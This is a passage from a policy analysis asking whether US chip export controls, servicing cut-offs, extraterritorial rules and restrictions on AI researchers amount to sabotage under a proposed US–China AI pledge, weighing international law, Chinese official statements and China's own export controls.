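Other statements are narrower. The Bureau's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aims as preventing circumvention and keeping sensitive technology from being used against US national security. Keeping chips from the Chinese army need not mean slowing Chinese AI as a whole, but the two are hard to separate in practice because military and civilian AI use the same chips. Morrison Foerster read the whole series of rules as an effort to limit the computing available to Chinese companies for frontier models, both civilian and military.

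Washington has not consistently tried to slow China, however. It approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, pressed staff to approve such sales faster. A government that only wanted to slow China would be unlikely to do that. The first premise therefore looks true of the refusal to sell the best chips, but the policy as a whole also serves commercial interests.

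The second premise is probably also true, although nobody can say how large the effect is. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on high-end chips, not a lack of money. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of licensed chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Deliveries then increased. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. If the invented 90-day training run had been planned for 100,000 H200s, a company using only 10,000 would need 900 days to finish it. These companies also have older, Chinese and rented chips, so the 900-day figure shows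 only how little the licensed sales added.

By November, though, the United States was no longer the only obstacle. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia has stopped shipping them. China could presumably relieve part of its shortage by letting those chips in, so it would be odd to blame Washington for that part. But China cannot get Blackwell chips under licence even if it wants them.

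Evidence from the models themselves is less direct. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models. Chinese developers are plainly competitive, but this doesn't show what they would have built with all the chips they wanted, and their models are popular partly because open models are cheap. Cremean argues that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits even when officials carry them out efficiently, and may be counterproductive overall. The controls could slow Chinese developers for several years and still leave China with a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have had. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported in August that domestic chips were already taking over the Chinese market.

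Someone who regards the controls as sabotage could drop the second premise, since the hindrance definition covers any act meant to slow the rival, even one that fails. The argument would then depend on the claim that a hostile aim is enough to make an act sabotage.

If aim and effect are enough to make an act sabotage, the term covers too much. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviews the tools that the US government could use to shape AI and lists possible motives for each. It lists weakening a rival's AI and semiconductor industries as a motive both for export controls and for making it easier for foreign AI workers to get American visas, since the visas would draw engineers away from the rival. By the test of aim and effect, easing visa rules for that reason would be sabotage. So would a developer's decision to keep its model weights secret, if it did so partly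 to stop a foreign competitor from catching up.

A defender could narrow the claim to cases where the seller controls the only source of something essential. European competition law, for example, sometimes obliges a dominant company to supply a competitor because a refusal would shut the competitor out. The analogy helps explain why losing access to Nvidia's best chips hurts more than losing access to one supplier among many. But competition lawyers call such a refusal an abuse of dominance, and the duty to supply exists because a legislature or a court created it. Two governments could agree to a similar duty between themselves, but it would be clearer to call that a trade agreement.

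### What a seller may withhold

The main argument on the other side is that a seller may keep what it has, because withholding goods takes nothing away from the rival, whereas interference does. If the United States did not exist, China would have no H200s, so refusing to sell them leaves China no worse off than it would be in that case. But a developer whose cluster American hackers have slowed is worse off than if the United States did not exist.

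Whether export controls take something away from Chinese companies depends on the baseline. These companies bought Nvidia chips for years before 2022, wrote software for them and planned data centres around them. Compared with that trade, the controls did take something away. But an expectation of future sales gives a buyer only a weak claim unless the seller has promised to continue. Customers often lose suppliers, and people don't usually call it sabotage when a manufacturer discontinues a product.

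Defenders of the controls also point out that they are public, which matters to the purpose of a pledge. A Chinese developer that reads an American rule can look for other chips, but if hidden code slows its cluster, it may not know that anything is wrong. An open refusal can still cause alarm, but it makes clear who is responsible, so it does not lead developers to suspect that any failed training run might be an attack.

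Reversibility is a weaker point, partly because lifting a control does not restore lost time. The policy could also change back. One notice in January 2026 changed it for the H200, and another could undo that, so a company that obtains a licence this year cannot count on one next year.

The reasoning so far depends on the United States withholding something of its own. That is true of Nvidia's designs, but less obviously true of an ASML machine built in the Netherlands or of chips that a data centre in Malaysia has already paid for.

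### Rules for other countries' companies

The United States can apply its export controls to such companies through the foreign direct product rule, which lets the Bureau claim authority over an item made abroad if it was produced with American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on them. The November rule keeps the version that covers advanced chips and applies it worldwide.

A condition attached to a sale is much like a refusal to sell. If Nvidia may decline to sell to a Malaysian data centre, it may presumably sell on condition that the data centre does not serve Chinese developers, and a buyer who dislikes the condition can turn down the sale. Conditions imposed after the sale are harder to defend. Suppose a Malaysian company has been renting 5,000 H200s to a Chinese developer since October 2026, and the Bureau refuses the licence that the arrangement now requires. In February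 the company ends the contract halfway through a training run because it wants to keep buying American chips.

Nothing has been destroyed, so the destruction-only definition does not apply. The interference definition is harder to apply, because a system that the developer was using has stopped. Whether the act was unauthorised depends on who operates the system. The Malaysian company, which runs the machines, agreed under pressure to cut off its customer, but the developer, which ran the training, did not agree. A pledge that used the interference definition would have to specify whether a tenant's consent counts, and whether a government interferes when it makes someone else stop the system. A ban on indirect participation, like the one between India and Pakistan, could settle only the question about governments.

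In this case, the United States threatens not to sell to Malaysia unless Malaysia stops renting to China. Under the rule that Morrison Foerster quote, a data centre that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". No American official touches a machine, and a lawyer defending the rule could say that every step is a refusal to trade. The Chinese developer would reply that the rule stops its training run just as effectively as a hacker could.

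Governments caught between Washington and Beijing have a different complaint, which is that the United States is overruling them. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" and "extra-jurisdictional", and that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, insisted that the Netherlands must make its own decisions about export controls. *People's Daily* is the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper and has good reason to publicise a quarrel between Washington and its allies, but the objections it quotes are not claims that China is being sabotaged. A pledge between Washington and Beijing would not answer the Dutch objection, because the Netherlands would not be a party to it.

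### Equipment that the rival already owns

Ending service on installed machines is the act in this group closest to interference. A Chinese factory owns its ASML machines. If technicians and software updates stop coming, the machines will work less and less well and may eventually stop, even though nobody has tampered with them.

Whether a refusal to supply is sabotage depends largely on what the supplier had promised. An omission can be sabotage when the person had a duty to act, as the contractor in the British factsheet did. A supplier with two years left on a maintenance contract has such a duty, while one that declines to renew an expiring contract does not. If a supplier abandons its contract on a government's orders, the government has used the supplier to impair a working system. Withholding an update that fixes a known fault would fall somewhere between abandoning a contract and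 declining to renew it. Sending an update that switches the machine off would clearly be interference, and belongs with remote disabling.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has treated installed equipment differently from new supplies. In May 2026 it issued guidance confirming that exporters need licences for advanced chips going to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). But legitimate data centres could go on using, storing and servicing chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. The November rule departs from this approach for some rented chips, and the MATCH Act would do so for chipmaking tools.

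That earlier practice suggests a clause that a government unwilling to give up export controls might accept. Each side could still refuse new sales, but would promise not to order suppliers to break existing contracts for servicing equipment that the other side's developers and chipmakers already use. Those contracts would still expire, so the clause would give the rival time to find other technicians but would not guarantee service for the life of the machines. It would also give sellers a reason to offer shorter contracts.

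Cutting off access to models raises a similar problem. MacCarthy writes that an export-control directive could act as a "kill switch" and cut off foreign customers from an American model overnight. The customers never owned the model, so the developer would be withholding a service, but a company that had built its products on that service would see working systems fail without warning. A notice period would prevent most of the harm while preserving the developer's right to refuse.

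### The law on economic pressure

States have argued since the founding of the United Nations about whether economic pressure can be unlawful in the way that force is. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Brazil proposed adding economic measures to the prohibition, but the other delegations voted this down. Most international lawyers conclude that "force" in the Charter does not include an embargo. A rejected amendment is only secondary evidence of a treaty's meaning, but later texts support the same reading.

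The General Assembly returned to the subject in its Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, which dealt with economic pressure under the duty not to intervene in another state's affairs, not under the ban on force. Under the Declaration, no state may use economic measures to coerce another in order to obtain "the subordination of the exercise of its sovereign rights". Such coercion usually involves a demand, such as a threat to cut off grain unless the other government changes its foreign policy. A chip control meant only to keep China behind involves no demand. A control that Washington offered to lift in return for a concession would therefore fit the Declaration's description of coercion better than a permanent one, although China might well find the permanent control more threatening. A Chinese lawyer could answer that choosing a path of technological development is itself a sovereign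 right, and that the controls are meant to take that choice away.

The UN General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression is limited to armed force. Its examples include a blockade of a state's ports or coasts by another state's armed forces, so a navy that turned back ships carrying processors to Shanghai would be committing a listed act. A US refusal to license the export is not a listed act, although the MAIM literature tends not to distinguish between these two ways of cutting off chips. The list is not exhaustive, and the Security Council may decide that other acts amount to aggression, but the United States could veto any such decision about its own controls.

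The International Court of Justice considered an embargo in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). As part of a campaign against Nicaragua's government, the United States had stopped economic aid, cut the country's quota for sugar imports by 90% and, in 1985, banned all trade with it. The Court could not regard these measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. It added that a state need not continue a trading relationship for longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it to. In the same judgment, it held that the United States had broken customary law by laying mines in Nicaraguan ports, which was part of the same campaign and also hurt Nicaragua's trade.

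The exception for treaties applied in this case because the two countries had signed a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation in 1956. The Court found that the embargo violated that treaty, so refusing to trade can be unlawful when a state has made a treaty commitment to do so.

China has made a claim of this kind at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members promise not to restrict exports to one another except in defined circumstances. It filed a complaint against the chip controls in December 2022, two months after they began. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss the controls because they were a matter of national security. The WTO's main treaty on goods allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations, including trade in goods meant to supply a military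 establishment, and war or another emergency in international relations.

The United States holds that a member invoking the WTO's national security exception is the sole judge of whether it applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit, and held that it could check whether one of the situations listed in the exception existed. Under that approach the United States would have a reasonable argument, since advanced chips have obvious military uses. But the argument has become harder to make, because a panel might ask why the United States treated chips as too dangerous to sell in 2025 and then allowed their sale in 2026 with a 25% tariff.

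No panel appears to have ruled on China's WTO complaint, and a ruling might have little effect. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which has lacked enough judges to hear cases since the end of 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stall the ruling by appealing.

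## Why China calls the chip controls containment

China's case at the WTO concerns trade rules, but its diplomats also complain more broadly that the United States is using its hold over advanced chips to stop a rival from developing. They repeated the complaint on 17 November 2026, the day after the US Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*. Guo also accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls to go after China's high-tech industry.

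The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in a separate statement the same day that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and disrupted chip supply chains, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China would take countermeasures to protect its "sovereignty, security and development interests" if Washington persisted. The ministry listed development with sovereignty and security as something a state may defend, and much of the Chinese argument follows from that premise.

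Neither ministry mentioned containment or sabotage that day. Xi had spoken of containment in November 2023, when he met President Joe Biden in California. According to the Chinese account, he told Biden that stifling China's technological progress was a way of containing its development and depriving its people of their right to develop.

### What the Chinese terms mean

The word "containment" (*ezhi* in Chinese) recalls the American policy of limiting Soviet power during the Cold War. A Chinese official who uses it is accusing the United States of wanting to keep China weak in general, which is a more serious charge than wanting to keep a particular technology from China's army.

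Chinese officials use the word "suppression" (*daya*) freely, usually for what Washington does to particular companies or industries. In October 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry called this an abuse of administrative means to suppress Chinese enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Yet the US government had only declined to be a customer and had withheld nothing from China. A pledge that forbade suppression in this sense would limit a government's choice of its own software. Even the hindrance definition would cover a refusal to buy only if the buyer meant to slow the seller's AI development.

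Long-arm jurisdiction began as an American legal term for a court's authority over people outside its state. Chinese officials use the term for US rules that bind companies in third countries, such as Malaysian data centres that rent chips to Chinese developers. Their complaint is about who has authority over those companies, so it would stand even if the rules did not slow Chinese AI.

The Chinese phrase for a chokepoint, *qia bozi*, means seizing someone by the neck. It refers to a technology that China cannot yet make well enough and has to buy from a few foreign suppliers. In 2018 the science ministry's newspaper ran a series on 35 of them, including chips and the machines that print them. Americans use a similar image. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay critical of US policy, traces the chip controls partly to the spread of the "choke point" idea among Washington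 policymakers, particularly Jake Sullivan. Officials in the two capitals therefore mostly agree on how the controls work but disagree about whether using them is legitimate.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Shortly before Guo spoke, the United States and nine other participants in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, had signed a declaration in San Francisco. They proposed closer coordination on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply-chain security, according to Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). On 16 November, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the agreement. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* records Mao's reply that AI is "a shared asset of humanity" and that nobody should be "forming exclusive groupings". Mao did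 not name the United States or accuse it of holding China back, perhaps because Xi and Trump were to meet three days later.

The reply echoes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which China put forward the same month Washington first tightened the chip controls. In it, China says all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposes exclusive groups formed "to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposes the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain. The phrase about obstruction, which Mao left out, comes close to the hindrance definition because China is condemning an aim. The objection to monopolies is broader, since a company can have a monopoly without wanting to slow anyone down.

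China's 2020 proposal on data security deals separately with supply chains and attacks on data, two issues that the hindrance definition would combine. Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the proposal a few weeks after Washington tightened restrictions on chip supplies to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. A National University of Singapore (2020) briefing quotes Wang's complaint that individual countries were "bullying others and hunting companies". Under one clause of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020), states should maintain an open, secure and stable supply chain for information technology. Under another, they should oppose activities that "impair or steal important data" of another state's critical infrastructure. Under a third, companies should not take advantage of users' dependence on their products.

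Under that text, refusing to sell chips would breach the first clause, while hacking a power company to corrupt its data would breach the second. China did not need to call the refusal an attack to object to it. The second clause resembles the interference definition but adds theft, so Beijing has already proposed something similar for at least some systems.

The complaint about dominance is older still. In 2015 China, Russia and four Central Asian states, the founding members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, sent the United Nations a revised code of conduct for information security. They wanted to prevent states from using dominance in core technologies to undermine other countries' independent control of their information technology. McKune (2015), in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, traces this concern to Russian proposals of 1999, which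 concerned foreign influence through information as much as equipment. The code also served governments that wanted to control what their citizens read. The United States and others had rejected the first version, from 2011, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Governance*.

That first version does use the word "sabotage", but for harm to a state's "information space", not for trade. *Seizing the Diplomatic Initiative to Control Cyber Conflict* (2015) points out that what one state regards as sabotage of its information space, another may regard as free expression. An AI pledge that borrowed the code's language would raise the same dispute.

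### From a right to develop to a hostile act

The Chinese argument can be reconstructed as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every state has a sovereign right to develop, and developing AI is part of that right.
2. The United States uses its chip controls to hold back China's AI.
3. Deliberately holding back what another state has a right to do is a hostile act.
4. The chip controls are therefore hostile acts.

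This argument does not depend on how well the controls work.

The first premise has some support outside China. The UN General Assembly declared a right to development in a non-binding 1986 resolution, with only the United States voting against. That right might mean only that nobody may obstruct a country's own efforts, in which case an American hacker who slowed a Chinese cluster would violate it. If it also means that other countries have to help, refusing to sell chips would violate it too. The Chinese argument works only if the right includes a duty to help, or if withholding something can be obstruction.

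Some treaties give states a claim to technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, gives states that renounce nuclear weapons a right to take part in exchanges of peaceful nuclear technology. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that members of the Non-Aligned Movement have complained for years that trade restrictions hamper such rights. China took up this complaint in 2021, when it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses of technology. The United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) shows that the subject was still on the agenda that year. But China has not given up anything in AI in return for access to chips. A non-sabotage pledge could be such a concession, and Beijing might well ask for chips in exchange.

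International lawyers call a government's unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion, and stopping trade is a standard example. Someone in Beijing could reasonably see the chip controls as politically hostile, and an American lawyer could be equally right that they violate no general legal duty.

To treat the chip controls as sabotage because they are hostile, one must also assume that any hostile act meant to slow AI development is sabotage. None of the Chinese government texts discussed here contains that premise. The ministries speak of coercion, suppression and disrupted supply chains, but they do not call the controls sabotage. A Chinese negotiator might argue that they are, but that would go beyond the official position.

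Translation could blur the difference between sabotage and trade measures. The usual Chinese word for sabotage, *pohuai*, also means to damage or undermine, and is commonly used about market rules or trust. If the Chinese text of a pledge used *pohuai* without defining it, an official in Beijing could read it as covering trade measures, while a reader of the English text might think of bombs and malicious code.

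### The security answer and its critics

American officials answer that the controls protect national security. According to The Cairo Review, their case rests largely on military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces, and on the possibility that the chips could be used in supercomputers that model weapons. The European Union has defended export controls in more general terms. When a UN committee debated the Chinese-sponsored resolution in 2022, the Czech representative said on the EU's behalf that such controls support non-proliferation. According to a UN summary of the debate, the representative also said that a report by the Secretary-General had found no evidence that existing controls were "excessive or undue". The American chip controls were weeks old at the time, so that finding is weak evidence about them.

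China accepts that security can justify some controls, since its complaint that Washington has overstretched national security and abused export controls implies that both have a proper use. The two governments disagree about how far security reasons reach and who may judge them. Chinese officials also often treat the stated reasons as insincere. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, a reporter asks about an alleged Chinese spy at Nvidia, and Mao replies that Washington should stop fabricating spy stories "as a pretext for imposing technology restrictions".

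However, American officials may sincerely believe that the most advanced AI will decide the balance of power, in which case national security is their reason for holding China back. They could admit that the controls are meant to do this and still deny that it makes them illegitimate, just as a country may refuse to sell a rival the engines for its warships. Evidence about American motives could not settle the dispute in that case, because both sides would already agree on the motive.

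Like Beijing, the Cairo Review essay describes the controls as an effort to contain China. It argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no link to the army. It also argues that Chinese companies with military links would be unlikely to send sensitive data to rented chips abroad. That objection also applies to the November 2026 rule. But a developer could train a general model on rented chips without using any military data, and the army could adapt the finished model in China. If the developer published the model's weights, the army could download them without having any link to the developer.

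The essay mainly objects that the controls are costly and dangerous, rather than that they violate a Chinese right. It blames them for damage to the chip industry, for Chinese retaliation and for blocking cooperation on AI safety. It also says that they dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute unwillingly, a point the Dutch government would probably agree with.

### China's own export controls

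In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed restricting or banning the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Chan (2026), in *China implements restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for defence. It could also restrict exports of models that have certain world-leading capabilities or at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size, though the draft does not name them. In early November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed.

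The commerce ministry said it wanted to protect security, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. These reasons are respectable and closely resemble Washington's. They are hard to reconcile with China's 2023 initiative, which called for making AI technologies available to the public on open-source terms. If officials treated posting a model's weights online as an export, a Chinese developer might need permission to release its largest models openly. American businesses that use Chinese open models would then lose access to later versions. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI "an international public good", but the draft would let Beijing decide who receives some of China's best models.

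Since August 2023, China has also required exporters to have licences to sell gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and defence equipment. *Navigating the great game of chokepoints* (2024), from the Dutch security think tank HCSS, cites this as a case of Beijing using its "dominant position" in critical raw materials. In the 2015 code, China had objected to much the same conduct.

In December 2024, a day after Washington expanded its chip controls, China generally banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 and has now suspended it again, from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy,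 told the newspaper that the suspension showed goodwill. Zhou also defended China's controls, saying their clear signals let companies prepare. This resembles the argument that American controls are fairer than hacking because they are public.

China's ban will return in two months unless Beijing renews the suspension, and that deadline puts steady pressure on Washington. The ban is therefore better suited to coercion than Washington's standing refusal to license Blackwell chips, though Washington can also bargain with its H200 licences.

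Beijing later claimed authority over foreign companies through its controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several of these metals, and the Cairo Review essay predicted that the restrictions would stop production at some electric-car makers. That October it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. China's foreign ministry would presumably have called this rule long-arm jurisdiction if an American official had proposed it. Beijing suspended the plan a month later, before the main provisions took effect.

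China has even said openly that it wants to hold another country back. In February 2026 it restricted exports to certain Japanese companies and organisations, and Global Times reported that the commerce ministry called this a justified and lawful way to curb Japan's "remilitarization". The ministry evidently does not think an export control is wrongful just because it aims to stop another state from developing something.

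A Chinese official could reply that the metals ban was retaliation for American controls, and that retaliating is different from starting a dispute. This is a fair defence of the 2024 ban. It fits the AI list less well, because the ministry gave security reasons for that list, and it hardly fits the controls on Japan at all. China's own controls don't refute its complaint about American chip controls, since a government can complain of conduct it also engages in, but they do suggest that Beijing's third premise is too strong. In practice, the Chinese government appears to believe that holding a rival back is acceptable when the danger is real and the control is proportionate, which is roughly what Washington believes.

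### What each side would give up

If the two governments signed a pledge that used the interference definition and said nothing about export controls, the United States could still withhold 30,000 of the chips for the hypothetical training run and delay a Chinese developer by 39 days. The pledge would forbid China from causing the same delay by secretly interrupting an American developer's cluster. Under the theory of MAIM, a state that fears falling behind relies on sabotage, so the trailing side would give up more. China could therefore see the pledge as banning its ways of responding while still allowing export controls, the main American tool.

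The imbalance is smaller than that comparison suggests, because a pledge that doesn't mention export controls would also allow China's. Beijing could bring back the metals ban in January and restrict its largest models without breaking the pledge. But these measures are a poor substitute for chip controls. A gallium shortage raises costs across many industries, including in countries outside the dispute, and it may take a long time to affect any American training run. The United States also has the strongest models, so losing access to Chinese ones would hurt its businesses more than its leading developers.

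A pledge that didn't address trade disputes would also leave a legal gap. China's commerce ministry has threatened "countermeasures", by which it probably means trade restrictions. In international law, though, countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach of an obligation. If Beijing concluded that the chip controls broke an obligation owed to China, a Chinese lawyer could argue that the pledge did not rule out a proportionate cyber operation in response. The pledge could close this gap by stating that it remains binding during disputes about other matters, including trade.

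A pledge that used the hindrance definition would remove the imbalance by forbidding chip controls, but it would also forbid Chinese controls with the same purpose. Beijing would lose the leverage that probably helped bring about the trade truce of November 2025. Because the definition depends on intent, each government would insist that its own controls were for security and that the other's were meant to slow it down. They could accuse each other of a breach on the day they signed, with no agreed way to decide who was right.

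American negotiators may prefer to keep chips out of the discussion, as Bessent did when he said the November understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. But Beijing has already connected U.S. restrictions to the AI dialogue. In October, its commerce ministry demanded that Washington lift its restrictions on Chinese AI companies and urged it to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Xinhua. If the Americans proposed a non-sabotage pledge in that dialogue, the Chinese side would probably ask about export controls first.

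## Restrictions on researchers

As well as restricting goods, the American chip rules of October 2022 stopped many Americans from working in China's advanced chip factories. A government has several ways to deprive a rival of skilled people. Roughly from mildest to gravest, it can refuse them visas, forbid its own nationals to work for the rival, stop its own researchers from leaving, hire the rival's staff, put pressure on their relatives, detain them or kill them. Any of these could delay an AI project, but the destruction-only and interference definitions describe harm to machines, buildings and data, not to people.

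### How far American laboratories depend on Chinese researchers

The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality. A later study by the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still there in 2025.

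Figures for individual companies are scarcer. Of the first 11 researchers whom Meta named for its superintelligence laboratory in mid-2025, seven had earned their first degree in China. A rule that removed Chinese nationals would clearly hurt American developers, though this evidence does not show that their work would stall.

Chinese developers seem to depend less on the United States. A Hoover Institution study of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Although the United States has the stronger position in chips, China probably has more influence over the people in its rival's laboratories.

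### Who may enter, work and leave

The main American visa measure aimed at Chinese researchers is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in 2020 and President Biden left in place. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military-civil fusion. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", but by August Trump was saying that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

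Refusing visas to a rival's researchers slows the rival only if they would have learned something in America and taken it back, since those refused usually stay at home and work there. Fischer and colleagues list depriving a rival of insight into AI projects as a motive for vetting visas, and warn that vetting can also cause American companies to lose talent.

The October 2022 rule required "U.S. persons", who include citizens and permanent residents, to have a licence before supporting advanced chip production at Chinese factories. According to Gordon's *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* (2022), the rule could affect hundreds of executives and engineers. Naura, a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, told its American employees to stop research work at once. The chipmaker Yangtze Memory Technologies asked its American citizens and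 green-card holders to leave, according to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working for Chinese semiconductor companies*. Two American suppliers, KLA and Lam Research, temporarily cut ties with Yangtze Memory, according to RSIS (2022), a Singapore school of international studies.

eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, as in force in August 2026, covers people who authorise, deliver or service particular items for advanced chipmaking. It exempts clerical work, as well as Americans employed by companies based in the United States or listed allied countries, unless Chinese owners hold a majority. An American who repairs a foreign-made machine in an advanced Shanghai factory for a Dutch company therefore needs no licence under this rule. An American doing the same repair for a Chinese company would need one, and the Commerce Department will normally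 refuse it. The rule does not cover AI research as such, though the same section forbids unlicensed support for Chinese military intelligence.

China's restrictions mostly limit foreign travel by its own researchers. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's owner had asked some staff to hand in their passports. Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that by May 2026 the authorities required leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail report, links the restrictions to fears that Western companies are poaching engineers.

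A regulation in force since 15 September 2026 gives exit bans a firmer legal basis. Under Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), officials may stop citizens who break export-control or technology-trade rules from leaving the country if the breach may endanger industrial or technological security. The article's other exit bans last between six months and three years, but it sets no limit for this one. Officials need not notify the person if doing so could affect national security. China's internet regulator said the rules were aimed at illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export violations* (2026).

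The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, with exceptions that include national security. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. A researcher in Hangzhou who is barred from leaving China may have a serious complaint against the Chinese government. The United States has a much weaker complaint, because it has no claim to a researcher whom no American company has hired.

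The founders of the AI company Manus, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, are a harder case. They were based in Singapore, and Meta had bought their company for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned them to Beijing, questioned them about foreign-investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The exit ban separated Meta, an American developer, from the founders of a company it had already paid for. A month later Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase, as Nusca (2026) reports in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*.

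### Hiring, threats and detention

Companies often hire each other's researchers, and governments help them. China's Thousand Talents programme, begun in 2008, offered scientists abroad money and laboratories if they moved to China. In 2025 Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a researcher at OpenAI. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make immigration easier for AI scientists. They present this as a way to compete, and discuss sabotage separately, under deterrence. Losing a researcher may badly hurt the old employer, but the researcher has chosen to go.

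Threats take away a researcher's choice. The closest reported case in AI involves the families of people working on China's own projects. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips abroad, though this is not a blanket ban, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. An American laboratory would worry more about an employee in California whose parents live in China.

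American prosecutors have documented this kind of pressure outside AI. In 2018 two men left a note at the New Jersey home of a former Chinese city official, promising that his wife and children would be all right if he returned to China and served ten years in prison. No public case appears to involve an AI researcher at a foreign developer, but someone could make the same threat to one.

Detention has a precedent in the technology dispute. Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of Huawei, in December 2018 at the request of the United States. Days later China detained two Canadians, and all three went home in September 2021. None of them was an AI researcher, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials feared the United States might use a detained AI executive as a bargaining chip in the same way.

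Arrests can also drive researchers towards the rival. In 2021 American prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, under the China Initiative, a programme against technology transfer. They dropped the case a year later. Gordon cites data showing that more than 1,400 Chinese academics gave up their American affiliations in 2021, 22% more than the year before. Other pressures, including the pandemic, may explain part of the rise.

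### Killing a project's scientists

The clearest precedent for killing scientists to hold back a technology comes from Iran. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four scientists and engineers reportedly linked to the nuclear programme. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work, was shot dead in 2020. Iran blamed Israel, which did not acknowledge the killings.

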